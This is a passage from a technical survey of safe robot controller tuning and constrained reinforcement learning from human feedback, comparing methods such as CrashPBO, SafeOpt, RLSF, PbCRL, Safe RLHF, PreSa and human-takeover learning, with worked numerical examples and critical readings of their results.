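CrashPBO had the fewest crashes and the highest performance when new settings were compared with the best so far, and the reported 63% drop in crashes comes from that row. But an engineer without a crash button could already limit crashes to 0.18 per trial by comparing pairs of new settings, and CrashPBO's crash rate is about 39% lower than that. The differences in performance are small compared with the variation between test functions.

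The test functions also suit the method. A simulated crash happened whenever the score fell below a threshold, set so that about half of all settings crashed. The crashes were therefore always in the worst areas and never next to the best setting. Real controllers often work best near their limits, and the fastest backflip may differ only slightly from one in which the robot falls. A crash there would also lower the estimates for good neighbouring settings, and the tests do not measure how much worse the method would then perform.

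#### Results on real robots

In the quadcopter experiment, crashes were worth avoiding even when nothing broke, because they took time. Three members of the laboratory each tuned two timing parameters of a backflip over 15 trials. All three started from the same settings and ended with different flips, one small, one round and one fast. Each person crashed two or three times. A crashed trial took a median of 75 seconds, compared with 25 seconds otherwise. At the mean times of 77 and 34 seconds, three crashes in 15 trials would take up about 36% of the session. Nobody tuned the quadcopter without the crash button, so this experiment doesn't show how many crashes the button prevented.

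One experiment compared methods on a pendulum that a motor swings upright by turning a horizontal arm. The researchers tuned three parameters over 20 trials per method, then repeated the experiment with a 5 g weight attached.

| Failed swing-ups | CrashPBO | Ordinary preferences | Random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| 5 g weight | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

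The difference is in the same direction as in the simulations, but 4 against 8 in 20 trials could easily be chance. One of the shared starting settings failed under CrashPBO but succeeded under the ordinary method. The human-guided methods took about 15 minutes for 20 trials, while random settings took 5, so involving a person slows tuning when each trial lasts only a few seconds.

### Which crashes a sensor could report

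In the pendulum experiment without the weight, the person pressed the crash button eight times: four times for failed swing-ups and four for swings that were too aggressive and could wear out the machine. The driver of a third robot, a self-balancing unicycle called the Mini Wheelbot, rejected four settings for unstable motion on a figure-of-eight course and three for turning too slowly on a ramp.

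| Reported crash | What a sensor could measure | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter hits the ground | Height and tilt | Nothing |
| Pendulum never reaches upright | Pendulum angle | Nothing |
| Pendulum arm swings too far | Arm angle | How much wear is acceptable |
| Wheelbot becomes unstable | Tilt and how fast it changes | How much wobble is acceptable |
| Wheelbot turns too slowly | Turning rate | How slow is too slow |

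Sensors could have recorded most of these events without anyone pressing a button. They could also have measured how close each successful trial came to failing, such as whether a swing stopped 2 degrees or 40 degrees short of the limit.

Recording crashes separately from preferences would also help when several people tune the same robot. A setting that crashes the quadcopter does so for every user, so the second and third users could have started with the first user's crashes already in the model. Preferences vary more from person to person, and a setting that turns too slowly for one driver may suit another. CrashPBO stores crashes and preferences as the same kind of comparison, so nobody can later reuse the crashes without the preferences.

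The button is still useful for failures that nobody anticipated, such as a cable that starts to catch on the arm. A practical design would let sensors report the listed crashes and leave the button for any others. CrashPBO would need no new mathematics for this, because its input is whether each trial crashed, regardless of how the crash was detected.

### Combining cheap numbers with passenger preferences

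Software can also reduce the number of trials by predicting what a person will like. In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) tuned five weights in the planner of a simulated self-driving car. The weights determine how strongly the planner avoids speeding up, braking, cornering forces, and sudden changes in forward or sideways acceleration.

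The automated signal came from recordings of human drivers. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the range of speeds that different people chose around a track, then scored each simulated drive by how likely it was under that model. They ran 100 of these evaluations, the first 80 to explore the settings widely and the last 20 to look for high scores. A passenger was prompted to compare pairs of drives only after these evaluations were finished.

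Their more successful method adds a correction to the cheap estimate:

passenger's score = cheap estimate + correction

The program learns the correction from the passenger's answers, much as Residual Reward Models correct a rough reward. The Gaussian process also measures how reliable the initial estimate is at each setting. Suppose a smooth drive's estimated score is 1 point higher than a brisk one's, and the passenger's own inconsistency has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the estimate is exact, the model predicts an 8% chance that the passenger will choose the brisk drive. If the estimated gap has a variance of 1.5, the chance is 24%. Choosing the brisk drive therefore leads to a larger correction when the initial estimate was considered reliable.

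The alternative method treats the two sources as related scores and learns how closely they are related. It was less consistent over five repeats, and Theiner and colleagues suspect that a few answers are not enough to estimate the relationship well.

Tuning from preferences alone took 10 to 15 comparisons, or 20 to 30 drives, to match what both combined methods achieved using only data that required no passenger feedback. The combined methods also proposed fewer poor drives during the comparisons, which matters for comfort because a real passenger has to sit through each one.

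The passenger, however, was a scripted teacher. Its preferences came from the same type of statistical model as the automated signal, fitted to the speeds of one driver instead of many, so the signal was bound to measure the kind of thing the teacher judged. A real passenger might care about the distance to a parked lorry or the timing of a brake before a bend, and the head start would shrink if the speed profile predicted these poorly. The saving of 20 to 30 drives is best read as what a good automated estimate can achieve.

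The automated signal also estimated preference, not safety. If an engineer replaced it with a collision count, the learned correction could cancel out the count, as can happen with Residual Reward Models. A measured hazard therefore needs its own model and limit.

### Four ways to use a safety signal

Three older methods handle safety differently from CrashPBO. *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) introduced SA-LineCoSpar, which combines human safety labels with a safety filter. *C-GLISp* (Zhu, Piga and Bemporad, 2021) estimates from human labels how likely a setting is to work. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended SafeOpt, which takes its safety signal from sensors.

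| Method | Who or what reports a violation | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| CrashPBO | A person | Lowers the score of the setting and its neighbours |
| SA-LineCoSpar | A person, while a safety filter runs | Excludes settings with a low estimated score |
| C-GLISp | A person | Penalises settings that seem likely to fail |
| SafeOpt | Sensors | Excludes settings unless measurements show that they are safe |

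#### SA-LineCoSpar

Cosner and colleagues wanted a four-legged robot to walk between obstacles. A control barrier function limited how fast the robot could close the gap to each one. The robot's cameras misjudged distances and its legs didn't follow commands exactly, so the function needed extra margins. One parameter set how quickly the gap could shrink, and three others set the size of the margins.

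The margins derived from theory are large enough for the worst case, but a simulated robot that used them stayed safe and stopped making progress towards its goal. The researchers therefore gave up the worst-case guarantee and let a person choose the balance between safety and progress. In each round, the robot tried three settings, and the person compared them and labelled each one safe or unsafe.

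Both kinds of answer feed a single score, and a setting counts as unsafe if its true score is below 0. The program tries a setting only if

estimated score − 0.5 × standard deviation > 0

A setting with an estimate of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 passes because the estimate minus half the standard deviation is positive (0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1). With a standard deviation of 0.8, it fails (0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1). The rule is lenient, since a setting that only just passes still has about a 31% chance of being unsafe according to the program's model.

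Cosner and colleagues accept this because the filter keeps running underneath, so an unsafe setting is undesirable but not necessarily catastrophic. They ran 30 rounds in simulation, 7 in the laboratory and 3 outdoors on grass, for 120 runs in total. Minor safety violations occurred in simulation, and the real robot passed between the obstacles with the final settings. The evidence comes from one robot, and tuning stopped when the user was satisfied, so it is better evidence that the approach can work than of how safe the result is.

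The human safety labels partly duplicated a measurement, because the researchers also calculated the smallest safety margin in each simulated and laboratory run. In the laboratory, a motion-capture system recorded the true positions of the robot and obstacles. Software could therefore have labelled the simulated and laboratory runs. Outdoors, the robot had only its own cameras. If those cameras misplaced an obstacle by 10 cm, an automatic label based on them would repeat the error, but a bystander could still see the near miss. An automatic label is most useful when it comes from a sensor that the controller does not depend on.

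#### C-GLISp

Zhu and colleagues keep separate estimates of how much the person prefers a setting, whether it is feasible, and whether it is satisfactory, instead of using a single score for liking and safety. The program estimates feasibility by averaging the labels of past trials, each weighted by exp(−r²)/r², where r is the trial's distance from the new setting.

In the earlier example of three successes and one crash, suppose a new setting is 0.1 from the crash and 0.5 from each success. The crash then has a weight of 99 and each success has a weight of about 3, so the estimated chance that the setting is feasible is 9%. It would be 75% if all four trials were equally far away.

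The program turns a setting's chance of failure into a penalty. In the driving experiment described below, the default penalty for a setting that is certain to fail equals the gap between the best and worst estimated scores so far. The penalty shrinks when the program has predicted past labels badly. The search can therefore still enter an area that looks infeasible if the expected gain is large enough. A fixed collision penalty in reinforcement learning has the same weakness.

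On the hardest of three mathematical test problems, C-GLISp ended with a feasible setting in 96 of 100 runs, compared with 66 for the earlier version without feasibility labels and 33 for ordinary preferential Bayesian optimisation. Its caution made it less precise. It never came within 5% of the best possible result, while the earlier version did so in 28 runs. Zhu and colleagues argue that a feasible but less precise answer is better when failures are dangerous. These counts cover only the final settings, so they don't show how many infeasible ones the program tried along the way.

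In a more realistic test, Zhu herself judged 50 runs of a simulated car that had to overtake another vehicle, while the program tuned five parameters of the car's controller. She labelled a setting infeasible if the car hit the other vehicle or swerved back and forth, or if the controller did not calculate a command in the time available. The screen displayed the calculation time, so software could have checked the time limit for her. One of her criteria for a satisfactory run, that the car should move no more than 5 m sideways, was also measurable. The remaining judgements, such as whether a manoeuvre felt too aggressive for passengers, did need a person.

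#### SafeOpt

Berkenkamp and colleagues require every trial to be safe, not just the final setting. Each safety condition must be a number that sensors can measure and that is zero or higher when the robot is safe. For the coffee arm, it could be the smallest distance between the cup and the person during a pass, minus the required distance.

The method fits a separate Gaussian process to each safety number and starts from at least one setting that is already known to be safe. It also needs a limit L on how quickly the safety number can change as the parameters change. A new setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x in the current safe area satisfies

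lower bound on the safety number at x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ 0

Suppose the arm starts at a speed setting with a margin of at least 0.20 m, and L is 1 m per unit. Speeds up to 0.2 away are then safe. If the arm tries the fastest of these and the measured margin is at least 0.15 m, the safe area extends another 0.15, to 0.35 from the start. The program considers the settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe area, and next tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain.

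Under the method's assumptions, the probability that no trial breaks a limit is at least 1 − δ, where the engineer chooses δ. With δ = 0.05, the entire tuning session has at least a 95% chance of being free of violations. This guarantee is much stronger than a cost budget, which limits only an average.

SafeOpt measures both performance and safety with sensors, so it doesn't use preferences. But its rule for the safe area depends only on the safety measurements. An engineer could keep that rule and use a person's comparisons to decide which safe setting is best. In controller tuning, this would be the closest equivalent to maximising a learned reward under a measured constraint. The proof of safety should still hold, because the person's answers would never enter the safety model. The proof that the method finds the best setting would need new work, since a comparison gives less information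 than a measurement. None of the studies above tested this combination.

### When SafeOpt's guarantee fails

The weakest assumption is the limit, L, on how quickly safety can change. If the true value of L in the example is 3 m per unit instead of 1, a speed 0.2 away could have a margin of 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 m, and the arm would enter the forbidden space on a trial that the program had classed as safe. Engineers rarely know L in advance. The proof also needs a bound on how irregular the safety function is. This bound determines how wide the confidence intervals must be, but in practice researchers often set the width to a fixed number such as two standard deviations.

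Menn and colleagues tested SafeOpt with both correct and guessed statistical settings. With the correct settings, it had few crashes but performed no better than random search because it explored so cautiously. On standard test functions where the settings had to be guessed, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO and sometimes never left its starting area. Menn and colleagues developed CrashPBO, and more careful tuning might have helped SafeOpt, but an engineer with a new robot would also have to guess these settings.

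The contact force between the arm and the table is zero until they touch and then jumps, so a series of harmless trials can't be used to predict the first impact. A yes-or-no crash signal has the same problem. The distance to the table changes gradually, so it is a much better safety signal if a sensor can measure it.

Measurement errors must also average out to zero. A camera that always places the person 10 cm too far away breaks this assumption, and repeating the trial shrinks the program's uncertainty estimate without correcting the distance. The starting setting must be safe on the real robot, not only in a simulator that leaves out the weight of a full cup.

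Safety can also change between trials. The 5 g weight visibly changed how the pendulum moved, and a low battery or a worn joint could do the same. Berkenkamp and colleagues account for conditions such as battery level by adding them to the model, provided they are recorded. A result from a full battery then counts as only partial evidence about an empty one.

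## When the constraint itself must come from people

No instrument measures whether a lane change was reckless or whether a robot arm moved too roughly beside a frail person. Enforcing a cost budget still requires a cost for every step, and nobody can judge every step of a training run. The usual solution is to have a person label some of the behaviour as safe or unsafe and fit a cost model to the labels. The model assigns a cost to every step automatically, so a few thousand labels can cover millions of steps.

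A safety label shows which side of the limit a run falls on, which comparisons alone cannot show, but not how far the run is from the limit. This causes problems for some of the methods below.

### RLSF: labels on whole runs

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, introduced Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). It assumes that the task reward is already known, and repeats four steps:

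1. The robot records a batch of runs with its current policy.
2. A person watches the runs that contain something new, and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. A segment can be a single step or the whole run.
3. The program fits a cost model to all the labels so far.
4. The robot trains on the task reward and the learned cost, with a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the budget.

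An "unsafe" label on a long run does not show which step was at fault. In principle, a run is safe only if all its steps are safe:

P(run is safe) = P(step 1 is safe) × P(step 2 is safe) × … × P(step n is safe)

If the model gives every step a 99% chance of being safe, the product over 1,000 steps is about 0.00004. Numbers this small make the fitting unstable, so RLSF copies each segment's label to all its steps and trains an ordinary classifier on them. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a step approaches the share of that step's appearances that were in safe segments. The program gives the step a cost of 1 if that share is below half, and 0 otherwise.

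Suppose a person labels 100 passes with the coffee cup and marks 40 of them unsafe because the cup crossed above the laptop.

| What the arm does | Safe passes | Unsafe passes | Share safe | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the cup | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0 |
| Turns towards the laptop | 10 | 30 | 25% | 1 |
| Holds the cup above the laptop | 0 | 40 | 0% | 1 |

The turn is harmless, but it gets a cost because it usually comes before the mistake. The robot may then avoid that whole side of the table. If 80 of the 100 passes had been unsafe, even picking up the cup would have a cost of 1. Chirra and colleagues faced this problem in simulated driving, where an untrained car drove so badly that an evaluator would have had to mark every long segment unsafe. They used a separate label for each step instead.

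RLSF chooses which runs to show people by tracking the states they have already labelled. It converts each state into a short binary code that similar states tend to share, and treats a state as new if no labelled state had the same code. A person sees a run only if it contains enough new states, so there are fewer questions as the robot settles into familiar behaviour. In a test with about 2,000 labelled runs per method, this worked better than choosing runs at random or choosing those where the cost model's predictions were least certain. A new action in a familiar state does not trigger a question by itself, but the states that follow might.

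#### Results against a known cost

A script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels. The table compares RLSF with the same Lagrangian algorithm trained directly on the true cost. The comparison puts RLSF at a disadvantage because its figures are averages over six runs, while the known-cost figures come from that algorithm's best run.

| Simulated task | Each label covers | Reward, known cost | Reward, RLSF | Violations, known cost | Violations, RLSF |
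|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking under a speed limit | Whole run | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16% of steps | 0.05% of steps |
| Circling within a boundary | Whole run | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.4% of steps | 1.9% of steps |
| Reaching a goal past obstacles (budget 40) | One step | 26.2 | 24.7 | 34.2 per run | 35.1 per run |
| Pushing a box past obstacles (budget 35) | One step | 6.0 | 2.7 | 26.1 per run | 30.5 per run |

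Whole-run labels worked well for the speed limit, which a robot tends to break for long stretches. The obstacle tasks needed a label for every step because the obstacles are small and the robot touches them only briefly. At one second per label, a person would need about 17 minutes to label a run of 1,000 steps. The good results on obstacle tasks therefore depend on labels that, in practice, only software could supply.

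The learned cost can also serve more than one robot. Chirra and colleagues trained a cost model with a simple simulated robot that could only turn and move forwards or backwards. They left measurements of the robot's own motion out of the model's inputs, then used the model to train a four-legged robot without further labels. On the goal task, the four-legged robot had an average cost of 37.3, compared with 40.9 when it trained on the true cost, and earned slightly less reward. This wouldn't work for a limit that depends on the robot's body, such as how close people let a robot come when its arms are outstretched.

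### PbCRL: correct rankings with the wrong average

RLSF gives every unsafe step the same cost. Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), by Li and colleagues, instead learns costs of any size from answers about which of two runs is safer and whether each run is within the limit. It addresses the problem that learned costs can rank runs correctly and still have the wrong average, which adding safety labels does not fix.

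Suppose the budget is 20 and a policy produces five runs:

| | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D | Run E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 5 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 82 | 26 |
| Learned cost | 5 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 32 | 16 |

The runs rank in the same order in both rows, and only run E is over the limit in either. But the policy's true average is over the budget while its learned average is under it, so training would not correct this policy.

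Li and colleagues argue that real costs often resemble the upper row because a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to be in a hazardous place and go on colliding. The Bradley-Terry model tends to produce a more symmetric spread of costs. Stretching the upper end also does little to reduce its loss, since a gap of four points already means a 98% chance of the right answer.

#### The dead zone

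PbCRL shifts the scale so that the limit is at a learned cost of 0. An ordinary cost model would try to put unsafe runs above 0, but PbCRL tries to put them above a higher value, δ. The range between 0 and δ is called the dead zone. The probability that a run is unsafe becomes

P(run is unsafe) = σ( Ĉ − δ )

where Ĉ is the run's total learned cost and σ turns a number into a probability. Take an unsafe run with a learned cost of 1. Without the dead zone, the model gives it a 73% chance of being unsafe, so the prediction error that pushes its cost up is 0.27. With δ = 1, the chance is 50% and the error is 0.5. Unsafe runs therefore end up with higher costs, which raises the learned average.

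Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone makes high learned costs more common, but the learned costs may still differ from the true ones. When they set δ to 2, the robot became too cautious. During training, the program adjusts δ until the cost model predicts the same share of unsafe runs as the labels. In the example above, both rows have one unsafe run in five, so the program would leave δ unchanged, and none of the answers records whether run E cost 82 or 32.

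#### The signal-to-noise term

PbCRL also adds a term to the loss that spreads the learned costs out:

−ζ × (variance of the learned costs) / (entropy of the preference answers)

If the cost model gave every run nearly the same cost, the robot would get little guidance about what to avoid. The entropy measures how evenly the answers split between the first and second runs shown. If the order is random, the split is always close to even, so in practice the term mostly rewards variance.

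On the goal task, with a budget of 20, the robot's cost halfway through training was 24.8 without this term and 18.4 with it. The final reward rose from 20.7 to 23.4. A weight ζ ten times larger made training unstable and cut the final reward to 6.5.

#### Results

Each cell shows the average reward and the average true cost.

| Task (budget) | Known cost | PbCRL | RLSF | Standard Bradley-Terry |
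|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5, 20.7 | 23.4, 18.5 | 5.8, 8.2 | 24.3, 27.0 |
| Push (35) | 4.8, 36.2 | 3.2, 34.9 | 1.1, 20.1 | 4.1, 41.9 |
| Button (40) | 9.0, 38.3 | 8.7, 37.5 | −2.0, 4.3 | 9.0, 50.8 |

Robots trained with the standard Bradley-Terry cost model exceeded the budget by 20% to 35%, while those trained with PbCRL stayed just below it. On the button task, the standard model was slightly more accurate at telling safe runs from unsafe ones (82% against 80%), yet the robot trained with it exceeded the budget by 27%. An engineer who compared only classification accuracy would have chosen the model that led to the overrun.

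RLSF did badly here because Li and colleagues apparently gave it one label per run, whereas Chirra and colleagues had used one per step on the goal and push tasks. On the goal task, RLSF estimated a cost of 89.5 for a policy whose true cost was 8.2. The comparison shows how much worse RLSF performs on obstacle tasks when its labels are coarse.

PbCRL's results come from favourable conditions. A script answered 20,000 queries without error, which would take a person 39 hours at 7 seconds per query. The 18,000 queries made before training also used runs from an agent trained on the true cost. Such an agent would not be available in a real application, where the cost is unknown.

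### Safe RLHF and errors that add up

Separate labels for reward and cost come from work on language models. In 2024, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF. People compare two responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness, and they label each response as safe or unsafe. One model learns a reward from the helpfulness judgments, and another learns a cost from the harmlessness judgments. Constrained reinforcement learning then trains the language model on both.

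Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, argue that this approach suits robots less well. Safe RLHF treats a response as a single decision, but a robot makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and errors in the learned reward and cost accumulate over them. If a cost model were 0.02 too low at each step, it would be 20 too low over 1,000 steps, which is the entire budget of the goal task above. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but a robot trained against a learned cost tends to learn behaviour whose cost the model underestimates, so the errors along its path usually add up.

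Their alternative, PreSa, fits neither a reward model nor a cost model. It trains the policy directly on a fixed set of recorded clips, each with a safety label, and on comparisons of how well pairs of clips do the task. The score of a clip is

score = Σₜ β log [ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where π is the new policy, π₀ is a policy that imitates the recorded data, and β is a scale. The score is high if the new policy is more likely than the old one to repeat the clip's actions. Training makes the policy favour clips that people preferred, subject to a constraint that safe clips should score above average and unsafe ones below. For a 64-step safe clip, making each action 2% more likely gives a score of 1.27 when β is 1. If the average score is 0, the policy then agrees with the label with a probability of 78%. The constraint requires this probability to average at least δ (here an accuracy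 level), which was 0.9 or 0.95 in the main experiments.

A δ of 0.95 therefore limits disagreement with the labels but does not mean that 95% of runs will be safe. δ can still be used to adjust how cautious the robot is. In a simulated drone task, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, where the limit is 1, and reduced the reward only from 0.60 to 0.54.

The full results cover 38 simulated tasks in three benchmarks. Each cell shows the average reward and the average cost, which has a limit of 1.

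| Method | Safety Gym | Bullet Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward and cost | 1.06, 0.54 | 1.04, 0.68 | 0.80, 0.42 |
| Learned reward and cost (Safe RLHF) | 1.70, 0.32 | 1.49, 0.59 | 1.25, 0.37 |
| PreSa | 1.23, 0.25 | 0.81, 0.41 | 0.51, 0.32 |
| Imitating only safe runs | 0.75, 0.34 | 0.82, 0.52 | 0.58, 0.18 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the argument about errors, because they use the same algorithm to train the policy. Replacing the true signals with learned ones raised the cost by 43% to 60% and lowered the reward. PreSa was safer than Safe RLHF on all three benchmarks, but its average cost was still over the limit in Safety Gym. Imitating the safe runs did better there on both measures, although picking out those runs required the true cost.

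PbCRL, however, came close to its budgets with a learned cost model in runs of 1,000 steps. It collected 2,000 of its answers while the robot was training, so it could correct the cost model as the robot's behaviour changed. Gong and colleagues' argument is strongest for a fixed dataset, where the cost model can't be corrected this way.

They also ran one of the few tests with human labels, on two simulated driving tasks. People gave each type of label in a separate session, so that how they judged safety would not influence how they judged the task. They trained other methods on the same data, and people then judged the resulting drives without knowing which method produced each one.

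| Method | Safe drives, intersection | Safe drives, U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa, separate safety labels | 87% | 83% |
| One overall preference | 80% | 73% |
| Safe RLHF | 70% | 55% |

The advantage over a single overall preference is small. If each of the three training runs supplied 10 test drives, the gap between 87% and 80% is two drives out of 30.

When the researchers removed every comparison in which the preferred clip was unsafe, the average reward in Bullet Gym fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. This also supports keeping the two questions apart, since the robot can still learn how to do its task from a clip that shows a collision, as long as a separate label marks the clip as unsafe.

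### PREFINE: correcting a policy that already works

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that performs its task well but unsafely, and fine-tunes it on 100 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones, again without a cost model. At each step of a recorded run, the program samples an action from the current policy. It then trains the policy to prefer the recorded action if the run was safe, or the sampled action if the run was unsafe. Another term in the training objective keeps the policy close to the safe runs, and without it the robot's task performance dropped sharply.

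The fine-tuned policies met the cost limit in all seven Safety Gym tasks and four of the five Bullet Gym tasks. A simulated running robot's cost fell from 8.01 to 0.15, against a limit of 1, while its reward fell only from 0.99 to 0.86.

The method assumes that the policy's own action is worse than a recorded safe action and better than a recorded unsafe one. This is often false, since a safe run can include risky steps and the policy may already act safely. Verma and colleagues measured that 62% of comparisons for the running robot still had contradictory safety labels after 200,000 training steps. The method evidently tolerates a lot of noise, but it is hard to explain why it works by looking at the individual comparisons.

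Verma and colleagues used the benchmark's known costs and rewards to select their 120 labelled runs from a much larger collection. A person could label 120 runs in an afternoon, but would have to search through many more to find 100 that were both safe and successful.

PREFINE and PreSa also lack the automatic check that a cost model provides. Their safety information is only in the policy, so an engineer has no per-step cost to log, no signal for a safety filter, and no cost model to reuse on another robot.

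### Finding safety in a crowd's preferences

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* drops separate safety labels altogether. It relies on many people who want different things from a robot but object to the same dangers. The reward behind each person's answers is assumed to be

r(s, a) = personal reward + shared reward

where the shared reward is −K for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise.

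If K is large enough, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one. Suppose a clip has 50 steps and the personal reward at each step is between −1 and 1. An unsafe clip can then beat a safe one by at most 100 points on personal taste, so the safe clip is always preferred if K is above 100. An ordinary reward model trained on unlimited such answers will rank every safe run above every unsafe one, even though nobody labelled safety.

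Adding this learned reward to the reward for a new task is difficult because an engineer has to choose a weight for it, and because it also contains people's personal tastes. In one experiment, most users preferred a simulated robot to run forwards, and they contributed ten times as much data as the others. The reward model correctly gave unsafe runs low scores, but it also scored forward running too highly. That bias would interfere with a new task of running backwards.

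The paper's solution is to learn a set of skills instead of a single reward, each representing behaviour that some group of users would like. For a new task, a second policy chooses among the skills using only the task reward. Since every group avoids the shared dangers, every skill should avoid them too. In simulation, this method greatly reduced safety costs, and the robots did their tasks about as well as robots trained with the true safety signal.

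The approach suits dangers that nearly everyone recognises, such as collisions. Comfort is harder because people disagree about how close a robot should come, so there may be no shared limit to find. People also make trade-offs that the assumption excludes, such as accepting a slight risk of a spill for a much quicker delivery.

### Learning a limit from physical corrections

People can also show a robot where a limit is by pushing it away from danger while it moves. Safe MPC Alignment, a method from 2024, learns a constraint from such pushes for model predictive control (MPC), in which a robot repeatedly plans a short stretch of future motion. The method starts with a range of possible constraints. It assumes that people push towards safety, and uses the direction of each push to rule out constraints inconsistent with it. If each push ruled out half of the remaining range, seven pushes would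 leave less than 1% of the original range.

This puts an upper limit on how many corrections the robot can need, provided the true constraint is in the starting range. If it is not, the program can detect that no candidate fits and report this to the engineer, whereas a neural network would return the best fit it could find. However, an engineer must first describe the possible constraints with a small number of parameters.

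### What a learned constraint can guarantee

The reliability of a measured constraint depends on its sensor and the training that enforces it. With a learned constraint, the cost function itself may also be wrong, and the published proofs cover only part of this risk.

| Method | What the researchers prove | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| RLSF | A policy within budget on the learned cost is within budget on the true cost | States that nobody labelled, wrong labels, and errors in the fitted network |
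| PbCRL | Training settles on a locally best policy under the learned constraint | Whether the learned constraint matches the true one |
| PreSa | Agreement with the labels carries over to new clips from the same source | Whether the trained robot behaves like the recorded data |

RLSF's guarantee is the closest to what an engineer wants. An unsafe step never appears in a correctly labelled safe segment, so the cost model can err only by being too strict. But this holds only if the labels cover every state, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles. Loosening the budget to compensate for the strictness improved performance in one task, but loosening it too far loses the guarantee, and nobody knows the limit in advance.

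With 20,000 labelled clips and 95% confidence, the part of PreSa's bound that depends on sample size is about one percentage point. Another part, which depends on how flexible the policy network is, could be much larger. The bound does not support Gong and colleagues' conclusion that a policy that passes this test will very probably remain safe in use, because the trained robot produces its own behaviour and may reach situations that the recorded clips never contained.

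Wrong labels cause problems in practice as well as in theory. When Gong and colleagues flipped 20% of the safety labels at random, PreSa exceeded the limit in one of four tasks, and at 30% it did so in two. People's mistakes are also unlikely to be random. If everyone overlooks the robot's elbow because they are watching the cup, collecting more labels will not reveal the error.

An engineer can get a stronger assurance by saving some of the human labels for testing the finished policy. If a person watches 300 randomly chosen test runs and finds none of them unsafe, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs are unsafe. This takes 35 minutes at 7 seconds per run. The result holds however badly the cost model was fitted, but it applies only to that policy, under the test conditions, and to dangers a person can see. Contact, torque and joint limits still need their own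 sensors and budgets.

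## Comparison with preference-only learning and with human control

In most of the methods so far, people judge what a robot has already done. A person can also watch the robot while it acts and take over the controls when something is about to go wrong, and the robot can then learn from the intervention. Like an automatic limit, human control can protect against harm from the robot's first movement onward. It works without a list of hazards but requires someone's full attention.

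### Learning from takeovers

Suppose the coffee arm drifts towards the laptop. The supervisor grabs a joystick, steers the cup around the keyboard and lets go. The program now has a record of what the arm was about to do, when the person stepped in and how they corrected the movement. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several ways to use such a record:

- HG-DAgger trains the robot to imitate the corrections.
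- RLIF gives the robot a negative reward at the moment a person steps in, so the corrections themselves don't have to be good.
- HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, adds the corrections to the data for ordinary reinforcement learning.

In an early study of human control, *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee a program for four hours while it learned to play Atari games. They then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions about when to intervene. When the catastrophes were simple, this scheme prevented all of them without affecting the learning. But the researchers estimated that harder environments would need an infeasible amount of human labour. The second program was in effect a safety filter learned from a person,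 so a period of human control can also be used to build an automatic check.

Most later systems still rely on the operator to keep watching, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* assigns these tasks to a learned agent but keeps human takeover as a fallback.

A takeover provides more information than a comparison, as Bıyık argues in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*. At 7 seconds per answer, a person can make about nine comparisons a minute. If the robot acts ten times a second, a minute of human control supplies 600 corrected actions, though many will be nearly identical.

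The robot can also learn from the times when nobody steps in. MILE, a method that Bıyık describes, models the decision roughly as

P(takeover) = Φ( value of the person's action − value of the robot's expected action − c )

Here c is the effort of intervening, and Φ converts a number into a probability. If c is 2, a person who could improve on the robot by 1 point intervenes 16% of the time, and one who could improve on it by 4 points intervenes 98% of the time. So if the person was paying attention and did not intervene, the robot's action was probably acceptable.

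### Predictive Preference Learning

A robot that makes a mistake often repeats it a moment later, and the supervisor has to correct it again. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to get more out of each correction. Their method, PPL, works as follows for a simulated car:

1. The program predicts the car's path over the next ten steps, about one second, and displays it.
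2. If the path looks dangerous, the person takes over.
3. The program records that the person's action is better than the car's, both at the current position and at the next four predicted positions.
4. It trains the policy to imitate the person and to favour the preferred actions.

Step 3 turns one correction into five comparisons, but it assumes that the same correction would still be right a few steps later. A gentle turn that avoids the kerb now may be too gentle once the car is closer. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the robot's performance can fall short of the person's:

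shortfall = O( √(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist )

ε is the remaining training error, δ_pref is the error from reusing corrections where they no longer fit, and δ_dist is the mismatch between the positions in the comparisons and those the robot visits. Reusing each correction over more steps reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. In the driving tests, four steps worked best.

Five university students supervised the simulated car in heavy traffic. After 10,000 steps, the car trained with PPL completed 76% of test drives on its own, compared with 46% for PVP, the best earlier method. The students had controlled the car for 29% of the steps with PPL and 49% with PVP.

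The PPL session took 12 minutes. At 29% of that time, the student would have steered for about three and a half minutes but had to watch for all 12. Counting only the time in control, as studies of this kind usually do, therefore understates the human effort by a factor of more than three.

### OHP-RL on a real arm

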